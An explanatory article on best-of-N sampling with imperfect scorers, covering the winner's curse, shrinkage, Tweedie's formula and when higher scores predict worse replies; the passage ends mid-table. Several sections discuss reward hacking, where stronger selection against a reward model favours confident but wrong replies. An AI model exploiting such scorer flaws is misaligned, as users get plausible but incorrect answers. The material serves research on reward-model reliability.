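# Should selection under an imperfect scorer discard its highest-scoring candidates?

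## What does it mean to select candidates with an imperfect scorer?

A language model writes a reply piece by piece, picking each piece at random from the likely continuations, so the same prompt can produce a correct reply on one run and a wrong one on the next. Many systems use this variation by generating several replies to a prompt, scoring each one with a second program, and returning the reply with the highest score. This is usually called best-of-N sampling, where N is the number of replies. Each reply is a candidate, and the program that scores them is the scorer.

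A candidate can get a top score from an imperfect scorer because it is good or because the scorer overrated it. Overrated candidates are more common among the highest scores than elsewhere, which has led to the proposal to discard the highest-scoring candidates and choose the best of those that remain.

### One prompt, five candidates

Suppose a user asks what an £80 coat costs after a shop cuts its price by 25% and then raises the new price by 25%. The cut brings the price down to £60, and the increase adds a quarter of that, £15, so the answer is £75. A system draws five candidate answers, and its scorer gives them these invented scores.

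| Candidate | Answer | The reply | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | £75 | Short, with correct working | 6.1 |
| B | £75 | Correct, but the working is hard to follow | 4.0 |
| C | £80 | Long, fluent and confident; claims that the two changes cancel out | 7.8 |
| D | £60 | Stops after the price cut | 2.3 |
| E | £75 | The bare number | 3.2 |

Best-of-5 returns C, which is wrong, whereas a random pick would have been right three times in five. The scorer is still useful, because without C it ranks all three correct replies above the remaining wrong one. But it overrates long, confident replies. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives verbose, confident-sounding replies as a standard example of text that scores well without being more helpful.

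The five scores alone are not enough to identify C as flawed, because a careful and correct explanation might also have scored 7.8.

Best-of-N draws N candidates independently from the same model, scores each, and returns the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling them all, or changing the scale in any other way that preserves the order, leaves the winner unchanged. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the model itself produced every output that best-of-N returns. A rare flaw therefore does harm only if it appears among the draws. If the model writes something like C once in a thousand replies, five draws will include such a reply about 0.5% of the time, and a thousand draws will include one 63% of the time.

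### Where the scores come from

For open-ended text, the usual scorer is a reward model, which developers train on human comparisons. People see two replies to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the replies of many language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source. The person comparing them preferred the second reply, which was longer.

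To turn such choices into a scorer, developers take an existing language model and fit it with a final layer that produces a single number. They then adjust the model until the preferred reply in each pair tends to receive the higher number. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers reply 1 to reply 2 depends only on the gap between their scores r₁ and r₂:

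P(reply 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

In the coat example, C scores 1.7 points higher than A, so the reward model predicts an 85% probability that a person would prefer C. The training penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, which is 0.17 if they chose C and 1.87 if they chose A. Training adjusts the scores to lower the total penalty over many thousands of pairs.

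A reward model's scores predict which reply people would choose in a side-by-side comparison, so they track correctness only as far as those people notice errors. Someone who skips the arithmetic may well prefer C. As Liu and colleagues explain, only differences between scores affect these predictions, so adding ten points to the score of every reply to a prompt would fit the comparisons equally well. A reply that scores 7.8 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 5 on another.

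When an answer is either right or wrong, the scorer can be a verifier, which checks or predicts correctness. For code, the verifier may be a set of tests that run the program. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Malach (2026) drew eight attempts from a 7-billion-parameter model and chose among them using public or model-written tests. This method roughly matched a 32-billion-parameter model on one coding benchmark and beat it on three others, using about a quarter of the memory. Tests are also imperfect, because a program can pass all of them and still fail on an input they don't cover.

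Other verifiers are trained models. An outcome reward model learns from solutions labeled "correct" or "incorrect" and estimates, at each point in the text, the probability that the final answer will be right. A process reward model learns from labels on individual reasoning steps. Both produce many estimates per solution, which have to be combined into one score. Lambert's options include the mean, the minimum and the product. Under the minimum, one doubtful passage is enough to give an otherwise good solution a low score, while the mean can hide that passage.

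A third option is to have a language model judge the candidates, using written instructions about what makes a good reply. The judge can be the same model that wrote the candidates. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro generate many answers at random and check them itself, which raised its results on popular reasoning benchmarks above those of o1-Preview, an OpenAI model built for reasoning.

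Judges can also fail by giving different candidates the same score. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four candidates for each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The judge used only about 20 distinct values, and two-thirds of the pairs that Landesberg compared were ties. Selecting by these scores achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random selection. The paper illustrates the problem with four candidates whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge rates them all equal, the system selects at random and gets an average quality of 0.74. When Landesberg asked the judge to compare two candidates directly, ties fell from 60% to 4% of pairs and the share of the possible improvement rose from 21% to 61%, although 500 of the 7,000 pairs were deliberately easy. Much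 of the problem was therefore the coarse scale. Discarding the highest-scoring candidate would not fix this, because a tie doesn't identify any candidate as overrated.

### Where systems select in this way

One use is at answering time, when the system spends extra computation on a user's question and shows only the winning candidate. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics, using computation equivalent to 256 independent attempts and a trained scoring model to choose among them. The product that Anthropic released at the time did not include the method. According to Lambert, the "Pro" tiers of chat services often use related techniques. The candidates need not be text. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) applies the procedure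 to models that control robots, with 75 candidates at a time.

Developers also use scorers to choose outputs to train on, which is called rejection sampling. They draw perhaps 10 to 30 candidates for each of many prompts, keep those with the highest scores, and train the model further to imitate them. Showing C to a user misleads one person about the price of a coat, but training on C gives the model an example of bad arithmetic in confident prose.

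Selection for training can take the best candidates for each prompt or the best across all prompts. Lambert illustrates the difference with five prompts and four candidates for each. Taking the best candidate per prompt yields one for every prompt, while taking the five highest scores overall yields two for one prompt and none for another. *Poolwise* (2026) studies the second method and shows why a reward model can do well at one and badly at the other. If the model scores every reply to a certain prompt two points too high, the winner within that prompt stays the same, so best-of-N for a single prompt is unaffected. In the common pool, however, that prompt's replies crowd out better ones. Ordinary reward model training does nothing to prevent this, because comparisons between replies to the same prompt don't determine the overall level of their scores.

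### True quality and the quality curve

True quality is whatever the selection is supposed to maximise. In the coat example, it is correctness, scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a letter of condolence, it might be the preference of someone who has read the drafts carefully. Researchers can measure true quality in experiments, using answer keys or additional human ratings, but a working system needs a scorer because it can't measure true quality directly.

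A candidate's score quantile, written u, is the fraction of the model's possible replies to the prompt that score below it, with each reply weighted by how often the model would produce it. A candidate at u = 0.99 outscores 99% of what the model would write. The quantile differs from the candidate's rank among the N candidates actually drawn. The best-scoring of five draws has a quantile of about 0.83 on average, and the best-scoring of 64 about 0.985, so the winner's quantile tends to rise with N.

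The quality curve, Q(u), gives the average true quality of replies at score quantile u. The curve never falls if the scorer is perfect, and it is flat if the scores are pure noise. The next table shows an invented curve in four bands, for a scorer that is informative over most of its range but badly wrong in the top 1%.

| Score quantile u | Average true quality Q(u) | Chance that the winner of 5 is here | Chance that the winner of 64 is here |
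| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.40 | 3% | below 0.1% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.70 | 56% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.85 | 36% | 52% |
| 0.99 to 1 | 0.30 | 5% | 47% |

The chances come from a simple argument. The winner lies below quantile u only if all N candidates do, which has probability u^N. Weighting the quality curve accordingly gives the average true quality of the winner, V(N), in the form that Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use:

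V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du

For the invented curve, a single draw has an average quality of 0.56. Best-of-5 raises this to 0.73, but best-of-64 lowers it to 0.59. With 500 candidates it is about 0.30, because nearly every winner then comes from the top 1%. A defect confined to the top 1% barely affects a scorer's average accuracy. Gui and colleagues object that the usual tests of reward models average over a range of scores that best-of-N almost never uses when N is large.

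A fall like the one from 0.73 to 0.59 is an instance of reward hacking. *RubricArmor* (2026) credits the idea to Skalse and colleagues (2022) and defines it as raising an imperfect score in a way that lowers the true objective. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, apply the idea to selection at answering time, where stronger selection past some threshold lowers the average true quality while the average score keeps rising. In best-of-N, the strength of selection is N, and Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use the term in that sense. Because the definition concerns averages, one bad winner such as C does not establish reward hacking. A scorer can occasionally pick a wrong answer even if the average true quality of its picks improves with every additional draw.

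### The question

A system has N candidates for one prompt and a score for each. It has no answer key and cannot examine the candidates further. Should it ever return a candidate other than the highest-scoring one?

In the invented example, the answer depends on the bottom row of the table. Because quality averages 0.30 in the top 1%, a candidate from that band is a worse choice than one from the band below. If that average were 0.90 instead, quality would rise with score throughout, best-of-64 would average 0.87, and discarding the winner could only lower average quality. The scores look the same in both cases, so a system that has only the scores needs some prior knowledge of how its scorer behaves at the top. Knowing that the winner's score is probably too high (the "winner's curse") is not enough, because the runner-up may be even worse.

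Trimming, or discarding the highest-scoring candidates, would work in the coat example, where the system would drop C and return A. The system could instead draw fewer candidates, since three picked at random from these five would include C only 60% of the time. It could also choose at random among the highest-scoring candidates, which is called quantile sampling. A draw from the top three (C, A and B) would be right two times in three. Or it could use more scorers and treat a candidate's score as unreliable when they disagree, which would catch C if one of them were better at arithmetic.

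## If the winner's score is inflated, should the winner be rejected?

The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions for drilling rights. Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, engineers at the oil company Arco, introduced it in a 1971 paper. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, Arco had won every tract it bid on at one sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years, and the three had the job of preventing a repeat. Kagel and Levin's *Winner's Curse* reports that they claimed oil companies had earned unexpectedly low returns on offshore leases year after year.

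Suppose a tract holds oil worth $50 million to whichever company drills it. Nobody knows this, and five companies estimate its value at $30, $40, $50, $60 and $70 million. The estimates average $50 million, but if each company bids 80% of its own estimate, the one with the highest estimate wins and pays $56 million for the oil. *On Competitive Bidding* turned the engineers' argument into a mathematical model and found that the argument holds far more generally. Thaler (1988) suggests testing it in a classroom by auctioning a jar of coins. The average bid will probably be below the value of the coins and the winning bid above it.

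The same thing happens without rival bidders. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies a single decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the highest. In its simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision-maker expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. With 30 options, the disappointment grows to about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Each estimate is unbiased, so the bias comes entirely from picking the highest.

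Statisticians have long known the inflation of a winner's score as regression to the mean. If a second, equally noisy scorer rated the winner independently, its score would probably be lower, because the lucky error wouldn't repeat. Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, treats this inflation and regression to the mean as the same phenomenon, in which the largest few of many noisy estimates are likely to be substantial overestimates. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, add an example from animal breeding, where the offspring of the parents with the best measurements are above average, but by less than their parents were. In each case, picking the highest measurement favours lucky errors as well as high true values.

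### Overestimating the winner and choosing badly

When the three options are all worth zero, the overestimate is large, but choosing the winner loses nothing because the others are just as good. Smith and Winkler also considered evenly spaced true values with the same errors. The original paper understated the disappointment because of a simulation error, so the table uses the corrected figures from Smith and Winkler (2007).

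| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average overestimate of the winner | Chance that the winner is truly the best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

With a gap of 1, the winner's estimate is too high by about half a standard deviation, but the winner is still the best option 73% of the time. The runner-up is therefore the best at most 27% of the time. Gelman (2026) makes the same distinction in *The optimizer’s curse*, where the curse makes the decision-maker too optimistic about the result but doesn't mean the decision was bad.

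*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes overestimation from regret in experiments that compare treatments, such as two versions of a web page. Regret is the true value lost by not picking the best treatment. Suppose version A is truly worth 10 and version B is worth 9, but the experiment estimates A at 11 and B at 12. A company that picks B overestimates its value by 3 but has a regret of only 1. Correcting the estimate for B after the choice improves the company's forecast but leaves the regret at 1.

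Berman and colleagues simulated experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants. They recommend cross-fitting to estimate the winner's value when the treatments differ by a small or moderate amount. Cross-fitting picks the winner on one half of the data, estimates its value on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the results. But they recommend using uncorrected averages to choose between the treatments whenever the treatments truly differ.

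### Choosing by expected quality

The general rule is to pick the candidate with the highest expected true quality given its score. Let m(s) be the average true quality of all the replies to a prompt that would receive score s. A system draws N candidates independently and sees their scores, s₁ to s_N. Any rule that relies only on these scores gives each candidate k some probability p_k of selection, which may be 0 or 1. The expected true quality of its choice is

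p₁ · m(s₁) + p₂ · m(s₂) + … + p_N · m(s_N)

The probabilities add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of the candidates' expected qualities and can't exceed the largest of them. A rule reaches that maximum by always picking the candidate with the largest m(s). If m rises with the score, that candidate has the highest score. The quality curve Q(u) is m with scores converted to quantiles, so it rises exactly when m does.

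Replies that score 7.8 have an average quality of m(7.8), whether or not 7.8 is the highest score in the batch, so the winner in best-of-N should not lose further credit just for having won. The winner of an oil auction should, because a bidder knows only its own estimate when it bids, and winning reveals that its rivals thought the same oil was worth less. In best-of-N, the other scores belong to other candidates, and the system already has them when it chooses.

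The overestimate comes from treating the score as the expected quality. Even when a scorer is unbiased, meaning that replies of a given quality get the right score on average, replies with a given high score can be worse on average than that score. Smith and Winkler therefore recommend starting with a prior, a distribution of how good the options are likely to be before anyone estimates them, and using Bayes' rule to combine it with the estimates. This usually lowers the high estimates, which statisticians call shrinkage. The decision-maker then picks the option with the highest resulting expected value.

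### A worked example with 100 candidates

Suppose that true quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the scorer adds an independent error with the same distribution. Scores then have variance 2. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread, so on average half of any score is quality and half is error:

expected quality = score / 2

With 100 candidates, the highest score averages about 3.55, twice the winner's average true quality of about 1.77. The runner-up's score averages about 3.04, and its true quality about 1.52. Returning the runner-up instead of the winner therefore lowers true quality by about 0.25 on average. Discarding the top ten lowers it by about 0.89, half of what selection had gained over a random pick.

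The runner-up is truly better than the winner in about 40% of such batches, so a review of past choices would find many in which the system should have chosen the runner-up. But the system can't identify those batches in advance, and always choosing the runner-up would be wrong more often.

A noisier scorer makes the inflation worse without reversing the order. In general, the score shrinks by the factor

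α = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the error variance is 9 instead of 1, then α is 0.1. The winner of 100 now scores about 7.9 and is worth about 0.79, while the runner-up is worth about 0.68. Although the winner's score is ten times its worth, discarding it still loses about 0.11. As the noise grows, this loss approaches zero but never becomes a gain.

### Tweedie's formula

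This result doesn't depend on quality following a bell curve. Let z be a candidate's score, equal to its true quality q plus a bell-curve error with variance σ², and let σ² be the same for every candidate. Let f(z) be the density of the scores, which measures how common each score is. Tweedie's formula, which Robbins first reported in 1956, gives the expected quality:

E[q | z] = z + σ² · d/dz log f(z)

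To derive it, write f(z) as a sum over all possible qualities, where each term is the frequency of quality q times the bell-curve density of the error z − q. Differentiating the bell curve with respect to z multiplies each term by (q − z)/σ². Dividing the sum by f(z) turns it into an average over candidates with score z, so

f′(z) / f(z) = (E[q | z] − z) / σ²

The left side is the derivative of log f(z), and rearranging gives the formula. Where higher scores are rarer, f is falling and the correction is negative, so scores in the upper tail are too high on average.

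Differentiating the expected quality in the same way gives its slope, an identity that *A General Derivative Identity for the Conditional Mean Estimator in Gaussian Noise* (2021) credits to Hatsell and Nolte:

d/dz E[q | z] = Var(q | z) / σ²

The numerator is the variance of true quality among candidates with score z. A variance can't be negative, so expected quality never falls as the score rises, whatever the distribution of quality. In the example with 100 candidates, the variance of quality at any given score is 1/2 and σ² is 1, so the slope is 1/2.

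Suppose the model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, a correct answer has quality 1 and a wrong one has quality 0, and σ² = 1. A candidate that scores 1 then has a 15% chance of being correct, and one that scores 3 has a 58% chance. Quality cannot exceed 1, so the score of 3 is too high by at least 2, but that candidate is still the better choice.

The formula requires the density of the scores, f, and the size of the noise, σ², but not the distribution of true quality. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* describes the formula's use in genetics, where researchers estimate the density from a very large number of measured effects. A system could likewise estimate f by drawing many replies to a prompt, but it would have to learn σ² another way, for example by comparing scores with human ratings.

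*Tweedie Calculus* (Torres, 2026) derives similar formulas for other kinds of noise, but the proof that expected quality can't fall as the score rises relies on bell-curve errors with the same spread for every candidate. If errors are heavy-tailed, or their spread depends on quality, expected quality can fall near the top scores.

### When some scores are more reliable than others

Even with bell-curve errors, the highest score need not win if the system knows that some scores are noisier than others. Each score then shrinks toward the average by its own factor:

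expected quality = average + α_k · (score_k − average)

Suppose candidates for a prompt have an average quality of 5 with variance 1, and a single rating by a language-model judge has an error variance of 4. For a candidate the judge has rated once, α is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. If the judge rates a candidate 16 times with independent errors, the error variance of the average falls to 0.25 and α rises to 0.8.

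| Candidate | Ratings | Average score | Expected quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F | 1 | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| G | 1 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| H | 16 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

H is the best choice despite having the lowest score. Trimming would discard F and return G, the worst of the three. If F's 8.0 had been an average of 16 ratings, F would be the best candidate, with an expected quality of 7.4, and trimming would still discard it.

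A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives a similar example with ten boxes of coins. One box holds 50 coins and is accurately labelled. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels have large random errors and range from 36 to 60. The accurately labelled box has only the sixth-highest label, so someone who discarded the box labelled 60 would go on to the one labelled 56, which also holds 45 coins.

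In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charities whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 for half the charities and 200 for the other half, the "speculative" ones. The highest estimate belonged to a speculative charity 93% of the time, although speculative charities were no better on average. Ignoring them saved nearly twice as many lives as picking the highest estimate overall. Multiplying the reliable estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2 before choosing saved even more. This correction didn't change the order among charities with equally reliable estimates. titotal warns that in practice people rarely know the spread of true effects or the size of the errors, so a badly chosen correction could make the choice worse.

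### Rejecting every new candidate

A winner can also be worse than an option the system already has. Hu and Tang studied language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model writes four new versions, and the system keeps the best one if it beats the current version on a small set of test questions. After the first round, most rewrites did harm, and only 4% to 39% improved on the current version.

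In this situation a small measured gain is more likely to be luck than improvement. Suppose the average rewrite changes accuracy by μ points, the true effects of rewrites have variance s², and the measurement errors are independent with variance e². The winner's expected gain is positive only if its measured gain exceeds −μ · e²/s². If the average rewrite lowers accuracy by 3 points and e² is twice s², the winner needs a measured gain of more than 6 points. Below that threshold the system should keep its current instructions. It shouldn't switch to the runner-up, because the runner-up's expected gain is even lower.

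In full runs, however, a version of this rule did no better than keeping any rewrite that scored higher. With 16 test questions, it ended 2.1 points lower on average (standard error 1.1). This may be because reusing the same questions also inflates the current version's score, which already makes it harder to replace. Using more test questions had a clearer effect. Going from 16 to 256 cut the gap between the system's own score and its accuracy on separate questions from 13–20 points to 1–5. It also raised the smallest model's true gain on a question-classification task from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but brought no clear improvement on school mathematics.

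### Errors that more data will not remove

The errors so far have been random, so independent new measurements would average them out. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies errors that remain when an analyst fits the same kind of model to new data. It examines 55 papers in *Management Science* that used a statistical model to choose a better policy and reported the improvement. Of these, 53 also used a model to estimate the improvement, including 35 that used the same model that had chosen the policy.

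To see how far such estimates can be off, Bastani and colleagues simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 American locations, with every assignment giving the same expected employment rate. The standard method still estimated gains of around 60%, within the range of 22% to 75% in published work on refugee matching. The inflated estimate did no harm to employment in the simulation, because every assignment was equally good. The simulation also doesn't show that refugee matching fails in reality. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism privately, one of the original teams established gains with a method that doesn't rely on a model's predictions.

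In a simpler example from the paper, the winner has an inflated score and is also a bad choice. Suppose a company can set a discount anywhere between 0 and 1. The true benefit rises steadily from 0 to 100 as the discount goes from 0 to 0.99, then drops to 0 at a discount of 1. An analyst with unlimited data from randomly chosen discounts fits a straight line through zero. The line is very accurate for most discounts, with a root-mean-square error of about 6 points overall. But it is highest at a discount of 1, where it predicts a benefit of 99.5 and the true benefit is 0. Fitting a second line to new data doesn't expose the mistake, because it gives the same line. Discarding the top-scoring 1% of discounts would make the best discount, 0.99, the new winner.

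## When does a higher score predict a worse candidate?

The straight line in the discount example was accurate almost everywhere, but its highest prediction was for the worst choice. For a scorer, the equivalent is a quality curve Q(u) that starts to fall before u = 1. Whether this happens depends mostly on how the scorer's most extreme errors behave and whether bad candidates get larger errors than good ones.

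### From the quality curve to the value of best-of-N

As the first section explained, the winner's average true quality, V(N), is an average of the quality curve, weighted by how likely the winner is to come from each quantile. A candidate at quantile u beats its N − 1 rivals with probability u^(N−1), and any of the N candidates may be the winner, so

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du

To see when V(N) falls, add one more candidate. It changes the result only if it beats the current winner, and the system then moves up the quality curve from the old winner's quantile to the new one. The move crosses a given level u if the first N candidates are all below u and the new one is above it, which has probability u^N · (1 − u). Writing dQ(u) for the change in the quality curve at u, Gui and colleagues obtain

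V(N+1) − V(N) = ∫₀¹ u^N · (1 − u) dQ(u)

The weight u^N · (1 − u) is never negative, so an extra candidate can lower the average quality V(N) only if the quality curve Q falls somewhere. The weight is largest at u = N/(N+1), so the effect of adding the eleventh candidate depends mostly on the slope of Q around the 91st percentile, and that of the hundredth on the slope around the 99th.

The invented curve from the first section rises by 0.30 at u = 0.5 and by 0.15 at u = 0.9, then drops by 0.55 at u = 0.99. The gain from one more candidate is therefore

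0.30 · 0.5^N · 0.5 + 0.15 · 0.9^N · 0.1 − 0.55 · 0.99^N · 0.01

Going from 5 candidates to 6 raises average quality by 0.008. Going from 10 to 11 raises it by 0.0004, and going from 11 to 12 lowers it by 0.0001. Average quality therefore peaks at N = 11, at about 0.745, even though the defect is confined to the top 1% and only about one in ten batches of that size contains a candidate from there. It then falls with each additional candidate. Each extra candidate shrinks the first gain by half and the second by a tenth, but shrinks the loss by only a hundredth, so once the loss exceeds the combined gains, it remains larger. The same argument works for any quality curve that rises to a single peak and then falls.

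Khalaf and colleagues prove a related result for a wider family of selection methods. As selection gets stronger, average true quality changes direction at most once. It can keep improving, decline from the start, improve and then decline (reward hacking), or decline and then improve (which they call "reward grokking"). They state this for any bounded true quality, which is too broad, because the quality curve Q must also have at most one turn. For example, suppose average quality is 0.40 in the bottom half of the scores, 0.70 from there to the 90th percentile, 0.40 from there to u = 0.9999, and 0.90 above that. Then V(N) rises from 0.52 for a single draw to 0.58 at N = 3, falls to 0.40 at N = 50, and rises again to 0.72 at N = 10,000. According to Gui and colleagues, V(N) can have fewer turns than Q but never more. They add that an average over many prompts can have several turns even if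 each prompt's curve has only one, for example when quality peaks early on easy prompts and late on hard ones.

V(N) can rise even when some winners should be rejected. On the invented curve, going from five candidates to six still raises V(N), but a winner from the top 1% has an expected quality of only 0.30. A system using the curve would reject that winner and keep the winners of the other 95% of batches. Falling average quality is a late sign of the problem because it appears only once bad winners are common enough to outweigh the benefit of choosing from more candidates.

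### Merit or error?

Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an error that doesn't depend on quality. Take the question from the last section that the model answers correctly 10% of the time, where a correct answer has quality 1 and a wrong one has quality 0. A score of s then has two possible explanations. The answer may be correct with an error of s − 1, or wrong with an error of s. If p(x) is the density of an error of size x, Bayes' rule gives

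odds that the answer is correct = odds before scoring × p(s − 1) / p(s)

A correct answer always needs one unit less error than an incorrect one to reach the same score. How much more likely this makes the correct answer depends on how much rarer an error becomes when it grows by one unit. The table gives the chance that an answer is correct under three kinds of error. The first is the bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The second is the Laplace distribution, in which errors become rarer by the same factor with each extra unit, here about 2.7. The third is Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks like a bell curve near the middle but has a heavy tail.

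| Score | Bell-curve error | Laplace error | Heavy-tailed error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15% | 23% | 16% |
| 2 | 33% | 23% | 25% |
| 3 | 58% | 23% | 25% |
| 5 | 91% | 23% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 23% | 14% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 23% | 10% |

Under the bell curve, an error of 10 is about 13,000 times rarer than an error of 9, so an answer that scores 10 is almost certainly correct. Under the Laplace distribution, it is 2.7 times rarer, the same ratio as between errors of 2 and 1, so a higher score adds no further evidence that the answer is correct. Under the heavy-tailed distribution, it is only 1.5 times rarer. Any answer needs a very unusual error to score 10, and a wrong answer is almost as likely to get one as a correct answer.

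Gui and colleagues prove that these three outcomes hold for any quality with an upper limit, whether or not it takes only two values. They measure the price of a little more error by

ψ(x) = −d/dx log p(x)

For a bell curve with variance σ², this is x/σ², which grows without limit. For a Laplace distribution with scale b, it is 1/b for every positive error. For a t-distribution with ν degrees of freedom, it is (ν + 1)x / (ν + x²), which rises at first and then shrinks toward zero. If the price approaches λ as errors grow, then the expected quality q at extreme scores approaches

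E[q · e^(λq)] / E[e^(λq)]

where the averages run over all the replies to the prompt. This formula weights each reply by how much error its quality saves. When λ is infinite, only the best replies count, so expected quality approaches the best possible. When λ is positive but finite, expected quality levels off somewhere between the average and the best. When λ is zero, every reply has the same weight and expected quality returns to the average.

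Gui and colleagues find exactly how far the last section's result for equal bell-curve noise extends to other errors. If the error's density is log-concave, a higher score never predicts a worse candidate, whatever the distribution of quality. Log-concave means that as the error grows, each further step of the same size shrinks the density by at least as large a factor as the step before. The bell curve and the Laplace distribution both meet this condition. If the density isn't log-concave, a higher score predicts a worse reply for some mix of good and bad replies. Discarding the top candidate therefore can't help on average when the density is log-concave, however large the errors are, but it may help when the density isn't.

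Even when extreme scores are suspect, the highest-scoring candidate can still be a better choice than the runner-up. In the heavy-tailed column, the chance of a correct answer peaks at 26% for a score of about 2.3. If a batch contains scores of 10 and 2, the system should return the candidate that scored 2, which has a 25% chance of being correct, compared with 14% for the one that scored 10. If the scores are 10 and 0, it should return the candidate that scored 10, because the other has only a 6% chance of being correct.

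The decline can begin early. For a model that is right half the time, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best N is 5 if the errors have one degree of freedom, 11 if they have three, and between 22 and 24 if they have five. Tripling the size of the errors barely changes these numbers, because it reduces the benefit of selection at every N without changing the shape of the tail. In their simulations of up to 512 candidates, quality always peaked and then declined when the errors had six or fewer degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at 512, although in theory it must eventually fall.

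A small share of heavy-tailed errors eventually has the same effect. Suppose a scorer has bell-curve errors on 99.9% of replies but malfunctions on the other 0.1%, giving them wildly variable scores. Only 1.6% of batches of 16 contain a malfunction, so on a quality scale from 0 to 1, malfunctions can change the average quality of the selected replies by at most 0.016. In large enough batches, however, the highest-scoring reply is nearly always one the scorer malfunctioned on, and average quality falls back to that of a random pick. A test in which quality keeps rising up to batches of 16 is therefore weak evidence about batches of 1,000.

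Even in the favourable case, the last gains take many more candidates. If errors follow a bell curve and quality is spread evenly up to its maximum, the gap between the top-scoring reply and the best possible one shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(log N), so halving it means raising N to the fourth power, for example from 10 to 10,000.

### When bad candidates have noisier scores

Heavy-tailed errors can reduce the expected quality of the highest-scoring reply to the average, but an extreme score is evidence of a bad reply only if the errors are distributed differently for good and bad replies.

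Suppose scores follow bell curves, with correct answers averaging 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers averaging 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. A correct answer needs an error of one standard deviation to score 2, while a wrong answer needs 1.33, so a correct answer is more likely to get that score. To score 6, a correct answer needs an error of five standard deviations and a wrong answer needs only four, so a wrong answer is more likely to get that score. Wrong answers average one point lower, but at high scores their larger errors more than make up for the difference.

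The algebra explains why the spread wins in the end. For a reply of quality q whose score has variance σ²(q), the log of the density at score s is

−s² / 2σ²(q) + s · q / σ²(q) + smaller terms

Quality affects the second term, which grows in proportion to s, while the spread affects the first, which grows in proportion to s². If all replies have the same spread, the first term is the same for each and quality makes the difference. If the spreads differ, the first term eventually outweighs the second. Gui and colleagues prove that expected quality at extreme scores approaches the quality level at which the errors have the largest spread. If that level is the worst one, best-of-N approaches the worst possible quality as N grows.

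They tested this with simulated qualities spread evenly from −1.73 to 1.73, where the errors were 7.4 times larger for the worst candidates than for the best. The winner's quality clearly fell before N = 512 at four of the six levels of overall accuracy they simulated. The largest fall was 1.94, enough to leave the winner worse than a random pick. In one of these four cases, the scorer still ranked pairs of candidates correctly 83% of the time. When the errors were larger for the best candidates, the winner's quality was highest at N = 512 in all six cases.

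A language-model scorer could plausibly have noise of this kind. A wrong answer can be obviously wrong or very convincing, while correct answers to the same question may resemble each other and get similar scores. But the theory is about how widely scores spread at each level of quality, so it gives no reason to distrust a scorer whose errors are equally large everywhere or largest for good answers.

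### Competition between correct and wrong answers

When answers are either right or wrong, best-of-N succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyzes this comparison using extreme value theory, which describes how the maximum of many random draws grows with their number. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the maximum of n draws is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n), so the mean adds a fixed amount while the standard deviation determines how fast the maximum grows with n.

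With n = 2, the second draw helps if a correct answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. For bell curves, this means that correct answers have the higher mean, regardless of spread. As n grows, the difference in spread eventually matters more than the difference in means. There are therefore four possible outcomes, depending on whether correct or wrong answers have the higher mean and which have the larger spread.

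| | Correct answers have the larger spread | Wrong answers have the larger spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers have the higher mean | Accuracy keeps rising | Accuracy rises, then falls toward 0 |
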